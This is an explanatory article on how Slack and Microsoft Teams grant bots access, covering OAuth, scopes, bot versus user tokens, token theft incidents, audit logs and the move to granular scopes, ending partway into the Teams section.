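# Identity and permission models for bots in Slack and Microsoft Teams

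## What an app in a team chat is and how its requests are checked

Slack and Microsoft Teams are workplace chat services where people exchange messages in topic-based rooms called channels, share files and hold calls. Both services also let software take part in conversations. For example, a calendar program can post reminders in a channel, and a code-hosting service can announce a proposed change and take instructions about it. Slack and Microsoft call such a program an app, and the account through which it appears in conversations under its own name is a bot. A company's chat often includes salary discussions and unreleased plans, so it matters which messages an app can read.

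### Workspaces, channels and people

An organisation's own area in Slack is called a workspace. Microsoft calls it a tenant, which its *Quickstart* for developers defines as a dedicated instance of Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of accounts and registered apps. Each tenant represents one organisation and is separate from all the others.

In Slack, channels sit directly inside the workspace. Any workspace member can find, read and join a public channel, and search its messages. To join a private channel, a person must be added by someone already in it, and only people in the channel can search its messages.

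Teams has an extra layer. A tenant contains teams, which are groups of people, and each team contains channels. Standard channels are open to everyone in the team, while private channels are open only to selected members. A standard channel is therefore not public in Slack's sense, because colleagues outside the team can't read it. The exception is a channel in a team that includes the whole organisation, which Microsoft supports for up to 10,000 users.

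Channels can also span organisations. One Slack channel can connect up to 250 organisations, and all the connected workspaces can access its messages, files and history. The Teams equivalent is the shared channel, which people can enter only by invitation. An administrator must turn on a setting before anyone from outside the organisation can join one. Direct messages are sent outside channels, between two people or within a small group.

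A person's role also affects what they can see. In Slack, full members can access all public channels. Guests, who are typically contractors, interns or clients, see only the channels they have been added to, and are either Multi-Channel Guests or Single-Channel Guests. Workspace owners and administrators manage accounts and settings. In Teams, a team's owner controls its membership, and a Teams administrator manages settings for the whole tenant.

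Suppose a firm has 120 members in one Slack workspace. All 120 are in the public channel #general, because Slack adds every member to its general channel and doesn't let them leave. Ana and Ben are planning a reorganisation in #reorg, a private channel that only they are in. Carl is also a full member, but he isn't in #reorg, so he can't open it and his searches return nothing from it. Dana is a contractor with a guest account. Slack doesn't add guests to the general channel automatically, so an administrator added her to #general, the only channel she can see.

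### What an app is

The app runs outside the chat platform. Microsoft warns developers that Teams "isn't a hosting service", so they must run the app's software on their own servers and connect it over the internet. They submit a manifest, a short file with the app's name, the address of its server and the features it uses. The platform then notifies the app's server of events, such as a new message in a channel, and the server sends requests back, for instance to read or post a message.

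Neither Slack nor Microsoft receives an app's code, and a developer can change the app's behaviour at will after people have installed it (Chen, Gao and colleagues, *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, 2022). Reviewers can compare the permissions an app requests with the job its developer describes, but they can't inspect how it does that job. The platform therefore has to exercise most of its practical control when a request arrives.

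Chen and colleagues distinguish three roles that an app can play, and a single app can play all of them at once.

- It can add features to the workspace. With Google's app installed, a Slack user who types "/gcal" gets their recent schedule. Other apps replace a bare link with a preview of the page behind it.
- It can chat as a bot. People send it direct messages, share files with it or invite it into a channel, much as they would a colleague.
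- It can act for a user. Somebody looking at a file on Dropbox's website can press a button there, and Dropbox's app posts the file in Slack. Colleagues see a file that appears to come straight from that person.

The last role has the most awkward consequences. When an app posts in #general as Ana, the message appears to come from her, whereas all 121 people there can see that software posted it if the app posts as a bot.

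Bots used to be simple programs that answered a few fixed commands. Microsoft's *Apps in Teams* now says that bots have "evolved into agents", meaning conversational AI apps that can summarise discussions and automate tasks. It still lists them as one type of Teams app, alongside tabs (web pages inside Teams) and message box extensions.

### How an app gets its permissions

An app needs someone's permission before it can read anything. Both platforms handle this with OAuth 2.0, an internet standard for giving a program limited access to an account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that OAuth replaced, in which people gave the outside program their password. The program had to store the password, usually in readable form, and could do everything the account's owner could. The owner could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut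 off all the others too, and a break-in at any one of them exposed the whole account.

In Hardt's example of the alternative, a woman wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the printing service's request there, without giving the service her password. The server then gives the printing service a token, a string of characters that stands for a specific, limited permission.

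In Slack the permission comes in units called scopes. A scope covers one set of actions or data, such as reading messages in public channels, and according to Slack's *Scopes* "an app has no access by default". The developer decides which scopes the app needs. Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* then sets out how the app obtains them:

1. The app sends a person to a Slack page, using a link that contains the app's ID and the list of scopes it wants.
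2. The person reads the list and approves it.
3. Slack sends the person's browser back to the app's own address with a temporary code, which expires after ten minutes. The app's server returns the code to Slack together with a secret that Slack shares with the developer, and Slack issues the token in exchange.
4. The app attaches the token to every request it makes from then on.

The app first receives a temporary code instead of the token because the code passes through the person's browser, where somebody might copy it. A copied code is useless without the developer's secret. The token is a bearer token, which means that anyone who has the string can use it, so the developer must guard it like a password.

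When Chen and colleagues examined Slack and Teams, the person installing an app had to accept all of its permissions or do without it. Slack now lets developers mark some permission scopes as optional, and the person installing the app can refuse those and accept the rest.

The woman in Hardt's OAuth example owns the photos, so her consent is enough. In a workplace chat, one person can sometimes install an app that reads messages written by many others, such as the 121 people in #general. Chen and colleagues found that by default any user could install any app on either platform, and that other users were not notified. Organisations can require an administrator's approval first, and Microsoft lets only administrators consent to certain powerful permissions, but most of the people who wrote the messages still have no part in approving the app.

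### Two checks on every request

Scopes are coarse because Slack defines them in advance for all its customers. There is a scope for reading private channels, but there can't be one for reading a particular channel, such as #reorg. An app that needs to work in one private channel must request the same scope as an app that works in fifty.

Chen and colleagues describe a two-level check that the platforms apply to each request. The platform first examines the app's token, whose scopes determine which *kinds* of thing the app may access. It then applies a runtime check, made at the moment of the request, to decide whether the app may access this *particular* channel or message. A request has to pass both. Scopes stay as they were at installation unless somebody goes through the approval again, while ordinary users control most of the conditions of the runtime check and can change them at any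 time.

Suppose Ben has posted a draft timetable in #reorg, and Ana wants a note-taking app to fetch it. The firm has already installed the app, which works through its bot. The app's server sends Slack the type of request described in Slack's *conversations.history method*. The request contains the token, the ID of #reorg, the time stamp of Ben's message (which Slack uses to identify the message within the conversation) and a limit of one message.

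Slack first checks the app's token and rejects the request if somebody has revoked it. If the token is valid, Slack checks its scopes. Because #reorg is a private channel, the app needs the *groups:history* scope to read its messages; the *channels:history* scope covers only public channels. If the token lacks *groups:history*, Slack refuses the request and returns the error "missing_scope".

If the app does have that scope, Slack then checks whether the bot is a member of #reorg. Nobody has added it, so Slack refuses again. Slack's list of errors has a separate entry, "not_in_channel", for a token that has no access to the channel.

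Ana then adds the app to #reorg, which changes only the channel's list of members. The app's server sends the same request with the same token, and this time Slack returns the text of Ben's message, his user ID and the timestamp.

Ana has also given the app access to more than one message. If the app sends the same request without a time stamp or a limit, the results start at the newest message. The app can then page back through the channel's entire history, including whatever Ben wrote before the app was added, because the check doesn't require Ben's agreement.

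Even with the right scope, the bot can read only the public channels it belongs to, whereas Carl can open any public channel in the workspace. If the app had used a token that acts for Carl, Slack would have checked the request against Carl's access, which covers every public channel and the private conversations he is in, but not #reorg.

Teams handled access differently when Chen and colleagues studied it. A user gave an app access to a message by mentioning the app in it with an @ sign, so users granted access to individual messages rather than whole channels.

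How far can one trust this picture? Slack and Teams are closed systems, and Chen and colleagues reconstructed the model from outside, by reading documentation and testing apps in private workspaces of their own. On Slack's side, at least, the company's documentation bears them out, with one error for a missing scope and another for a channel out of reach. The same structure also turns up beyond chat. Wan, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Scope*, found it in the add-ons that people install in Google Workspace and Microsoft OneDrive. There, an add-on with permission to edit files still can't edit a document if the person who installed it is only a viewer of that document. They write the rule as a chain of subsets:

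P(add-on) ⊆ P(authorised) ⊆ P(user)

An add-on can do only what its user authorised, and the user can authorise only what they could do themselves. The second limit doesn't hold for a Slack bot, because the bot has its own channel memberships. The app in #reorg can therefore read messages that Carl can't, even if Carl installed it.

Both studies found places where the checks fall short of what the model intends, and Chen and colleagues built working attacks on Slack and Teams. Some of the gaps are omissions. For example, Slack checked whether an app belonged to a channel but offered no way to limit which people it could send direct messages to. Another limitation is in the model itself, because both checks on a read request apply to the app making the request and not to the people who will see the result. If the note-taking app reads Ben's timetable in #reorg and posts a summary in #general,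 Slack will check that the app may read the first channel and post in the second, but not whether Carl and Dana, who will read the summary, may see what was in #reorg.

What an app can do in this firm depends on whether it acts under its own identity or that of somebody like Ana. It also depends on which permissions the app has, who had the authority to grant them, and which conversations it can reach with them, such as #general alone or #reorg as well.

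## Bot tokens and user tokens in Slack

A Slack app can act as itself or as a member of the workspace, depending on the token it sends with each request. A bot token represents the app's own bot, while a user token represents one member, and Slack treats requests made with a user token as if that member had made them. Slack's *Tokens* explains that bot tokens begin with "xoxb-" and user tokens with "xoxp-".

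An app can hold both kinds of token. It normally has one bot token per workspace, but it can collect a user token from every member who authorises it. In the firm with 120 members, an app that everyone authorised could hold one bot token and 120 user tokens. The app can access the bot's conversations with the bot token and each member's conversations with that member's user token.

### How an app gets both tokens at once

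The link to Slack's approval page can list bot scopes under *scope* and user scopes under *user_scope*. If *user_scope* is missing, the app gets only a bot token.

Once the person approves, the app's server exchanges the temporary code for its tokens. Slack's *oauth.v2.access method* includes a sample response from an app that asked for both:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
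| access_token | starts with xoxb- | the bot token |
| scope | commands, incoming-webhook | what the bot token allows |
| bot_user_id | an ID | the bot's account in this workspace |
| team | a name and an ID | the workspace where the person installed the app |
| authed_user: id | an ID | the person who approved the request |
| authed_user: access_token | starts with xoxp- | that person's user token |
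| authed_user: scope | chat:write | what the user token allows |

Slack's OAuth response puts the bot token at the top level and the user token inside the record of the person who approved the app. An older version put the user token at the top level, so a developer who updates an old app without reading closely could confuse the two tokens.

In the sample, only the user token has *chat:write*, the scope for posting messages. If the app calls Slack's ordinary posting method with its bot token, Slack returns a "missing_scope" error. With the user token, the call succeeds, but the message appears under the name of the person who installed the app. The bot can still post through a web address that Slack issues for the purpose, because it has the *incoming-webhook* scope.

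### One scope, two authors

Slack used to have separate *chat:write:user* and *chat:write:bot* scopes. Older apps could also specify in each request whether to post as the user, and if they didn't, Slack inferred the author from the token and its scopes. Slack has since replaced the two scopes with *chat:write*, which lets an app post as itself with a bot token and as the user with a user token.

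This is simpler for developers, but a list of scopes alone no longer shows whether an app can post as itself or as a user. Someone reviewing an app that requests *chat:write* also has to check whether the scope is for a bot token or a user token.

Even then, the name on a message doesn't prove who posted it. With an extra scope, *chat:write.customize*, a bot can set the name and picture on each message it posts. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* page describes using this to publish messages that appear to come from a member. Slack's rules for developers require that the member give permission and take some action that prompts the post. A message with Ana's name and photo could therefore come from Ana, from an app with her user token or from a bot using her name and photo. Apps can also abuse this kind of access to impersonate people or each other.

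### A reminder from the app, then from Ana

Suppose Ana installs a reminder app and approves *chat:write* for both tokens, and somebody adds the app's bot to #general. The app's server then sends Slack a request with the bot token, the ID of #general and the text "Timesheets are due at five." The reminder appears under the app's name.

Colleagues ignore the reminder, so Ana changes a setting in the app to make it come from her. On the second Friday, the server sends the same channel ID and text, but with Ana's user token instead of the bot token. The reminder appears under Ana's name, although she was at lunch when it went out.

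Ana then leaves the firm and an administrator deactivates her account. Slack signs her out, removes her from every channel and revokes her tokens. Slack's *Deactivate a member's account* states that deactivation doesn't delete a member's messages, so the reminder, which Ana didn't type, stays in #general under her name.

On the third Friday the app tries Ana's token again, but Slack returns the error "token_revoked" and no reminder appears. Unless the developer wrote the app to report such errors, people in #general can't tell why. The app could switch to its bot token, which still works, and post as itself. To post as a person again, it would need someone else, such as Ben, to authorise it, and the reminders would then come from Ben.

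Slack's documentation isn't entirely consistent about whether a bot token keeps working after the person who installed the app is deactivated. The installation guide lists deactivation of the person who first authenticated an app among the events that revoke a token, without distinguishing bot tokens from user tokens. But the guide for developers moving from older apps says that deactivating the installer "no longer has an effect on the app", and Slack tells administrators that bot users stay active while permissions granted by the departing member disappear. The installation guide's sentence most likely applies to user tokens or dates from the time of older apps.

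According to the University of Michigan's *Slack* support page, apps stopped working when the workspace administrator who had installed them left, and Slack did not warn the remaining members. The page is undated and may describe those older apps. The university recommends putting one administrator in charge of all installations or keeping a record of who installed what. Slack scheduled support for these "classic" apps to end in November 2026.

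An employee's departure can still disable a bot in one case. Apps that a firm builds for itself have collaborators, who manage the app's settings. If an administrator deactivates all of them, Slack deactivates the app. If Ana had built the reminder app and was its only collaborator, deactivating her account would have disabled the bot too, and a workspace owner would have to add a new collaborator to restore it.

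### Tokens for narrower jobs

Slack has several other types of token, most of which have little to do with who is posting in a channel. An app-level token, which begins with "xapp-", represents the app across all the organisations that have installed it. Developers use it for tasks that concern the whole app, such as listing every installation that can see a given event. A configuration token belongs to one person in one workspace, works only for creating and configuring apps, and expires after 12 hours.

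A workflow token is a short-lived bot token for a workflow, an automated series of steps that somebody starts in Slack. It expires after 15 minutes or when the step ends, whichever comes first. Until then, the bot can sometimes see a private channel it hasn't joined, which Slack calls "borrowed visibility".

If Ana starts a workflow in #reorg, the workflow can access that channel because she is a member and started it there. It can also access another private channel if she belongs to it and selects it in the workflow's form. This access is only for that task, and the workflow can't access her other private channels or act as her.

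### Stolen tokens

Anyone who has a token can use it, which makes an app's developer an attractive target. The developer's server stores tokens for every customer, so one break-in can expose hundreds of organisations without anyone attacking Slack itself.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how thieves used stolen tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chatbot for corporate websites, to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, the sales-software company that owns Slack. The thefts ran from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

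The attackers also stole tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 28 August Salesforce blocked Drift from connecting to Slack, and Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The figure of 700 is for the whole campaign, not for stolen Slack tokens. Larsen and colleagues document data thefts from Salesforce and a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts, but none of Slack messages.

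A similar break-in followed in June 2026 at Klue, which sells information about business competitors. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists Slack in its *Cybersecurity Alert* among the services whose tokens the thieves took. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that the breach had affected them, and the reported data thefts were again from customer databases such as Salesforce. A company's own security expertise does little to protect a token stored on another company's server. The victims included at least five cybersecurity firms, which Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, names as Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium.

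The harm a stolen Slack token can do depends on its type. A thief with the reminder app's bot token could post in #general as the app. A thief with Ana's user token could post as Ana and, if she had also approved scopes for reading, read her private conversations. An app that holds user tokens for 120 people is therefore a much more valuable target than one that holds only a bot token.

### What rotation and revocation change

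By default, Slack's bot and user tokens never expire. Slack's *Using token rotation* describes how a developer can turn on token rotation. Each access token then lasts 12 hours and comes with a refresh token. Before the 12 hours are up, the app's server sends Slack the refresh token with the app's ID and secret. Slack returns a new access token and a new refresh token, and the old refresh token stops working after a short grace period. A developer who turns rotation on can't turn it off.

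Token rotation works well against a thief who finds only an access token, for instance in an old log file, because the token expires after 12 hours. A thief who finds only the refresh token can't use it, because Slack also requires the app's secret.

Token rotation does less against a break-in at the developer's server, where the thief may find the access token, the refresh token and the app's secret together. The Drift thieves took both kinds of token. Even a thief who has only the access token can do a lot of damage in the 12 hours before it expires, because automated scripts can copy records in bulk, as they did in the Klue theft. A developer can also give Slack a list of internet addresses that the app's requests may come from. Slack then rejects requests from any other address, but this doesn't stop a thief who sends them from the developer's own server.

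The effect of revoking a stolen token depends on whether the app uses token rotation. Without rotation, revoking the token usually cancels the authorisation behind it, and the customer has to install the app again. With rotation, revoking cancels only that token, and the app stays installed and can obtain new ones. A thief who still has a working refresh token and the app's secret may therefore be able to get back in.

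Revoking a bot token also removes the bot from the workspace, but it doesn't revoke the user tokens that members have given the same app. In the reminder example, the bot would disappear from #general, but the app could still post as Ana. Uninstalling the app is safer because it revokes every token for the installation.

### Which token to choose

Slack currently advises developers to start with a bot token. In *Bot and user tokens explained*, a post on Slack's developer blog, Ussery (2026) recommends bot tokens for notifications, replies to commands and anything that runs on a schedule, mainly because an app that relies entirely on one person's token breaks when that person leaves. Ussery adds that a developer can add user scopes later if a feature needs them, but moving from user tokens to bot tokens means asking every user to authorise the app again.

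The risk of theft and the need to be honest about who wrote a message also favor the bot token, which is clearly the right choice for the timesheet reminder.

Ussery accepts that some jobs need a person's access. A bot can't change Ana's status to "on holiday" with its own permissions, and it ordinarily can't post in a direct message conversation between Ana and Ben. It also can't read a private channel unless someone has added it. Adding the bot to every channel where it might be useful would give a single token access to all of them. If a tool works for only one person, using that person's own access often limits it more tightly.

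Slack itself chose user tokens for AI tools. Its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, built on a standard for connecting AI programs to outside services, lets programs such as Claude and Cursor search and read Slack. They use user tokens, so an assistant working for Carl sees what Carl can see. Slack also has a separate version of the OAuth exchange, which it recommends to developers who need only a user token.

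User tokens also suit personal tools because they stop working when the user leaves the firm. An assistant that only searches Slack for Ana should stop when she leaves, and with a user token nobody has to remember to turn it off. This would be a problem for the timesheet reminder, because the other people in #general still need it after she has gone.

### What the audit log records

An administrator can't rely on the name shown in a channel to tell whether a person or an app did something. Slack keeps an audit log for this, but only organisations on its Enterprise plans can query it through the API described in Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API*. The log covers actions such as creating a channel or downloading a file, but it doesn't let administrators monitor the content of messages.

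The actor in each entry is always a user account. In Slack's example of an app creating a public channel with its bot, the actor is the bot's account. The entry also lists the app separately, with its ID and scopes, so readers can see at once that software created the channel.

The record is harder to read with a user token. By the same rules, if an app creates a channel with Ana's token, the entry should give Ana as the actor and name the app further down. A search for everything Ana did will return the app's actions mixed in with her own, and anyone who reads only the actor's name will attribute the app's actions to her. Slack's rules for the MCP server help a little by requiring every AI program that connects to belong to a registered app with a fixed ID, so that Slack can associate the program's requests with that app.

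Some firms use eDiscovery apps, which collect records for legal cases. When such an app downloads a file, Slack's log lists the person who installed the app as the actor, even if that person had no part in the download. An administrator who set up the app years ago can therefore appear to have downloaded thousands of files.

Slack gives more detail about its own assistant, Slackbot. When Slackbot edits a document for a user, the entry includes a reference to a related message in the conversation and an extra field, *acting_agent*, that identifies Slackbot, according to Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*. An investigator can distinguish Ana's own edits from those Slackbot made for her, and look up the message for more detail.

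## Slack's permission scopes and the end of the single bot scope

A token's type determines whose identity an app acts under, and its scopes determine what the app can do with that identity. Slack now has many scopes, so the timesheet reminder app can request only permission to post. Before Slack changed the system in 2020, the app's bot would have had to take a large bundle of permissions, most of which it would never have used.

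### How Slack names scopes

Most scope names consist of a type of object followed by an action, as in *files:write*. Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes* describes three kinds of action. *Read* lets an app get information about an object, *write* lets it create, edit or delete the object, and *history* lets it read the archive of messages in a conversation. The *channels:read* scope is easy to misunderstand because it lets an app list the firm's public channels but not read their messages.

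Slack also divides conversations into four types. In scope names, *channels* means public channels, *groups* means private channels, *im* means direct messages between two people, and *mpim* means group direct messages. A bot can hold these scopes, among others:

| Scope | What it lets the bot do |
|---|---|
| *channels:read* | list public channels and see basic information about them |
| *channels:history* | read messages in public channels it belongs to |
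| *groups:history* | read messages in private channels it belongs to |
| *im:history* | read its direct messages with one person |
| *mpim:history* | read group direct messages that include it |
| *chat:write* | post messages |
| *chat:write.public* | post in public channels it doesn't belong to |
| *files:read* | read files |
| *files:write* | upload, edit and delete files |

Informatica's *Scopes in Slack*, a setup guide for a data-integration product, lists four scopes for fetching a conversation's history. An app that reads every type of conversation needs all four. For posting, a single scope, *chat:write*, covers every type of conversation.

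Slack's *Legacy* list of permission scopes has 99 entries, some of them now obsolete. Slack once tried using fewer scopes by giving a new type of app a *conversations:history* scope that covered all four types of conversation (Slack, 2018), but it retired those apps in August 2021. Now that scopes are separated by conversation type, anyone who reads an app's list of scopes can see whether the app can read private channels or direct messages.

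### What the old bot scope contained

Slack launched what it now calls classic apps in November 2015. A classic app could request separate scopes for its user tokens, but its bot came with a single scope called *bot*, which bundled permissions together. Developers couldn't remove permissions from the bundle, and any other scopes they requested had no effect on the bot's token.

The single bot scope let a bot read messages in all four types of conversation, wherever somebody had added it. The bot could post in any public channel without joining it, and it could change the name and picture on its messages. According to Slack's guide for developers at the time, it could also add emoji reactions, upload files and pin messages. Through a connection called the Real Time Messaging API, it received all the messages and activity in its channels as they happened. Under the current system, Slack sends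 an app only the types of event that its scopes cover.

When Slack opened a public test of the replacement in 2019, it said that a "blanket set of scopes" could be more permissive than customers wanted or developers needed. It also expected developers to benefit because administrators would approve apps more readily if they could see what each one did. Slack's *Migrating classic apps* describes a similar problem and gives the scopes for files stored outside Slack as an example of permissions that most bots had but few used.

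The person approving an app also learned very little from the old scope. A bot that posted one reminder a week and a bot that analysed every conversation it joined both requested *bot*. Slack's *Understand app permissions* now advises users that an app requesting this scope is an older one that may have wide access.

### The new scopes and the postponed shutdown

Slack released granular scopes, which developers can choose one by one, on 22 January 2020. Workato's *Moving to granular permission scopes*, written for the automation service's customers, says that Slack would require them for new apps from 21 February. However, developers could still create classic apps through a separate link until 4 June 2024.

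Slack put more pressure on apps in the Slack Marketplace, its public catalogue. In December 2020 it stopped accepting new classic apps and updates to existing ones there. The developer Daniel Doubrovkine wrote that Slack would start removing unconverted apps from the catalogue on 18 November 2021. Slack's own timeline gives a later deadline of 27 May 2022, since when Marketplace apps have needed granular scopes.

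In September 2024 Slack announced that it would switch off classic apps. *Discontinuing support for legacy custom bots and classic apps* (2024) records how Slack moved the date from September 2025 to March 2026, then to May and then to 16 November 2026. In *Classic apps deprecation paused* (2025), dated 8 December 2025, Slack paused the plan after feedback from customers and developers, and promised that classic apps would keep working "for the foreseeable future".

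In September 2026 Slack still listed the retirement of classic apps as "On hold", with no new date, so classic apps and the bundled scope on their tokens most likely still work in December 2026. Some of Slack's developer pages still give the abandoned November date. Slack did shut down an even older type of bot on 31 March 2025, the custom bot that a firm created for itself without registering an app.

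### Why Slack couldn't convert existing bots

To convert old tokens automatically, Slack would have had to give each bot the entire bundle again or guess which parts it needed. Slack tells developers that it can't determine which scopes an app needs, so they have to go through the methods and events their code uses and pick the scopes for each.

A developer first chooses the new scopes in the workspace where they built the app, then changes the app's installation link and part of its code. Someone in every other workspace that uses the app then has to reinstall it and approve the new scopes. The new tokens don't work with the live message feed, so developers had to rewrite bots that relied on it. Doubrovkine, who maintained several such bots, ran the old and new versions side by side on one database while customers switched.

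Installing the granular version of an app doesn't cancel the classic version's permissions. If Ana installed the classic version and Ben later installs the granular one, the classic bot token keeps working. The firm may believe it has narrowed the app's access while the developer's server still holds a token with the full bundle of permissions. Somebody has to revoke the old token to remove that access.

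Slack's conversion tool also made it easy to keep permissions an app didn't need. For an app that had the *bot* scope, the tool ticks every permission in the old bundle, and the developer has to untick the unnecessary ones. Workato's instructions reduced its bot to 11 scopes, which didn't include the history of public or private channels. The bot could still receive direct messages and messages that mentioned it. Doubrovkine's slack-shellbot also met Slack's requirement, but it took all four history scopes plus *chat:write*, so it could still read the channels it was in.

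### The reminder bot before and after

Suppose the timesheet reminder app began as a classic app. Its bot could then do everything in this table:

| Ability | Scope for it now | Does the reminder need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Post in #general after somebody adds it | *chat:write* | yes |
| Post in public channels it hasn't joined | *chat:write.public* | no |
| Change the name and picture on its messages | *chat:write.customize* | no |
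| Read public channels it belongs to | *channels:history* | no |
| Read private channels it belongs to | *groups:history* | no |
| Read direct and group direct messages that include it | *im:history*, *mpim:history* | no |
| Add emoji reactions | *reactions:write* | no |
| Upload files | *files:write* | no |

Slack's developer post *Less Is More* likewise concludes that an app that posts a daily summary in a channel needs *chat:write* but not *channels:read*. *chat:write* should also cover scheduling the reminder, since Slack's page for *chat:write:bot*, one of the scopes it replaced, lists scheduled messages among the available methods.

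Despite its name, *reminders:write* is the wrong scope for a bot that reminds other people. It works with a user token and creates a personal reminder. Slack no longer lets an app set reminders for other people, and it began retiring that part of its interface in 2023.

The difference matters if Ana adds the reminder bot to #reorg, her private channel with Ben, to remind them both about a deadline. The classic bot could read everything they had written there. The new bot can post its reminder, but because its token lacks *groups:history*, Slack would refuse to give the channel's history to the bot's server or to anyone who stole the token.

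### Optional scopes

Granular scopes let developers request fewer permissions. On 12 March 2026, Slack's *Optional scopes have landed* (2026) announced optional scopes, which the person installing an app can decline. Slack shows them separately from the required scopes during installation. In workspaces where administrators approve apps, the administrators decide which optional scopes users can choose from.

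The reminder app's developer might add a feature that reads replies in #general and stops reminding people who have answered "done". The feature requires *channels:history*, which the developer marks as optional. If Ana leaves the box unticked, the weekly reminder works as before. The app has to check which scopes she granted and hide the new feature, or its requests will produce "missing_scope" errors. *Give users the power to choose* (Hernandez, 2026) advises developers to store the list of granted scopes that Slack returns with the token.

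If Ana ticks the box, she also lets the bot read what Carl and Dana write in #general, because a bot's scopes apply to its installation in the whole workspace.

Developers still decide which scopes are required. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, explains its requirements in *Slack Permission Updates FAQ 2026* (2026). Customers who decline the new required scopes can't talk to Sentry's bot through mentions or direct messages. Those who decline only the optional scopes can use its AI agent, but the agent can't read threads (the replies grouped under a message). Customers who uninstall the app must accept the required scopes to reinstall it.

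Slack promotes optional scopes partly as a way to increase installs, which gives developers a reason to use them, but also a reason to list scopes as optional when they should be required. For Marketplace apps, Slack forbids developers to mark a scope as optional if the app's main function depends on it.

### How Slack reviews scopes for its Marketplace

Developers who want a Marketplace listing have to justify each scope to Slack's reviewers by naming a finished feature that uses it. In *Less Is More*, Slack gives "Allows the app to read channel information" as an example of a bad justification, because it only repeats what the scope does. A good one would explain that the app lists channels so that users can choose where it posts notifications.

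Slack reviews apps more closely if they request broad access to messages, and more closely still if they also use AI. Its *Submission guidelines and requirements* requires an "enhanced review" for apps with generative AI that request extensive access to workspace data, or that could add themselves to private conversations. Any history scope triggers this review, as do *files:read* and the search scopes. Developers must disclose which model they use and how long they keep users' data. They may not train language models on Slack data, and their apps shouldn't join every public channel by default.

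Slack now examines AI apps more closely, but it has also relaxed a rule that would have excluded some of them. It previously considered an app unsuitable for the catalogue if it requested history scopes on a user token. It now allows those scopes where a clear use requires them, such as search or an MCP server.

Slack's Marketplace review has limits. Slack describes it as a "moment-in-time review" and doesn't inspect the app's code. Most developers can't submit an app until at least ten active workspaces have installed it, so its first customers use it unreviewed. Apps that a firm builds only for itself don't need a Marketplace listing. But once Slack has published an app, the developer can't add scopes without another review, and Slack says testing the changes can take up to six weeks.

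### What scopes can't limit

A scope limits the kind of data an app can reach and the kind of action it can take, but not the purpose. Atlassian's project-planning app Trello holds *channels:history* to respond when somebody mentions its bot in a public channel, according to Atlassian's *Requested scopes for the Slack app*. But the scope covers every message in the public channels the bot belongs to, including those that don't mention it. When Trello requests messages, Slack can't enforce the purpose that Atlassian has described to customers.

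Slack has a narrower scope, *app_mentions:read*, for messages that mention an app. It suits a bot that can answer from the mention alone. But if Carl writes "@helper, what did we decide?", the bot needs a history scope to read the earlier messages and answer him.

Scopes don't limit how much an app can read either. The note-taking app needed the same *groups:history* scope to read Ben's one message as to read the whole archive of #reorg. Slack separately limits how often an app can call a method, but this only delays bulk copying.

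Ussery (2026) explains in *Less is more* that an app keeps its scopes until somebody uninstalls it or revokes them. Token rotation doesn't change this, because the app gets a new token when the old one expires. If Ana installs an app to summarise a single week of planning, it can still read the channel a year later unless someone removes it.

Slack also has no scope that limits an app to a single topic. An app that summarises discussions about timesheets in #general can read whatever people write there about illness or pay. The closest scope to a narrow permission is *incoming-webhook*, which lets an app post to one channel, but Slack has no equivalent for reading.

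### Why agents ask for so many scopes

These gaps matter less for a reminder bot, because its developer knows in advance every type of request the bot will send. Ussery recommends that developers list their app's scopes before release, name the feature that uses each one, and remove any scope that no feature uses. This works well for an app with a few fixed functions.

An agent, in which a language model chooses what to read and which tools to use, can pass the same test with a very long list of scopes. If its only feature is answering questions about the firm's work, the answers might be in public channels, private channels, group direct messages or files. The developer can truthfully name a use for every reading scope, so the test removes almost no scopes from the list.

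If an agent lacks a scope in the middle of a task, it has to stop until somebody approves the addition. For a published Marketplace app, the developer must also have planned for the new scope and passed review. Developers therefore have a practical reason to request every scope they might need at the start, although Ussery lists requesting scopes "just in case" as a common mistake.

An app can need more scopes as it becomes more conversational. PagerDuty makes software that alerts technical staff to failures, and its *Slack Permission Changelog* records that its app gained *assistant:write* and *im:history* in March 2025. The company added *im:history* so that people could ask the app for help in direct messages. In December 2025 it added *files:read* so that the app could analyse files during an incident, but it requests that scope only from customers who turn on the feature.

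An earlier setup guide for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that people can connect to Slack, lists 22 scopes for its bot, compared with 11 for Workato's and one for the timesheet reminder. OpenClaw's 22 include all four history scopes and permission to read and write files, so in the conversations it joins, the bot can read about as much as a classic bot could.

The list is still an improvement on the single *bot* scope. It doesn't include *chat:write.public* or *chat:write.customize*, so the bot can't post in public channels it hasn't joined or change the name on its messages. An administrator can also see all 22 permissions and question any of them.

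An agent doesn't necessarily stop working if it gets fewer scopes. Slack's MCP server shows an agent only the tools that its token's scopes allow, and Hernandez points out that the agent then won't attempt actions it has no permission for. Without *files:read*, for instance, an agent might miss an answer in a spreadsheet but could still answer from the channels it can read.

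## App registrations, delegated permissions and application permissions in Teams

A Slack app gets its bot, scopes and tokens from one system, whereas a Teams app gets its abilities from two. Teams controls whether the app's bot can take part in a conversation, while Entra, Microsoft's directory, controls whether the app can fetch the organisation's messages, files and calendars. An app can therefore have little access in one and a great deal in the other.

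### The three records behind a bot

A developer creates three records for a Teams bot:

| Record | What it contains | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Entra app registration | a client ID, a secret and the data permissions the app wants | the app's identity and the data it can request |
| Bot registration | the client ID and the web address of the app's server | where Microsoft delivers messages meant for the bot |
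| App manifest | the app's name, its icons, the client ID and the places where the bot works | how the app appears in Teams and what installing it allows |

The app's server uses the client ID and secret to prove its identity to Teams and other Microsoft services, according to Microsoft's *Core Concepts*. The ID works like a username and the secret like a password.

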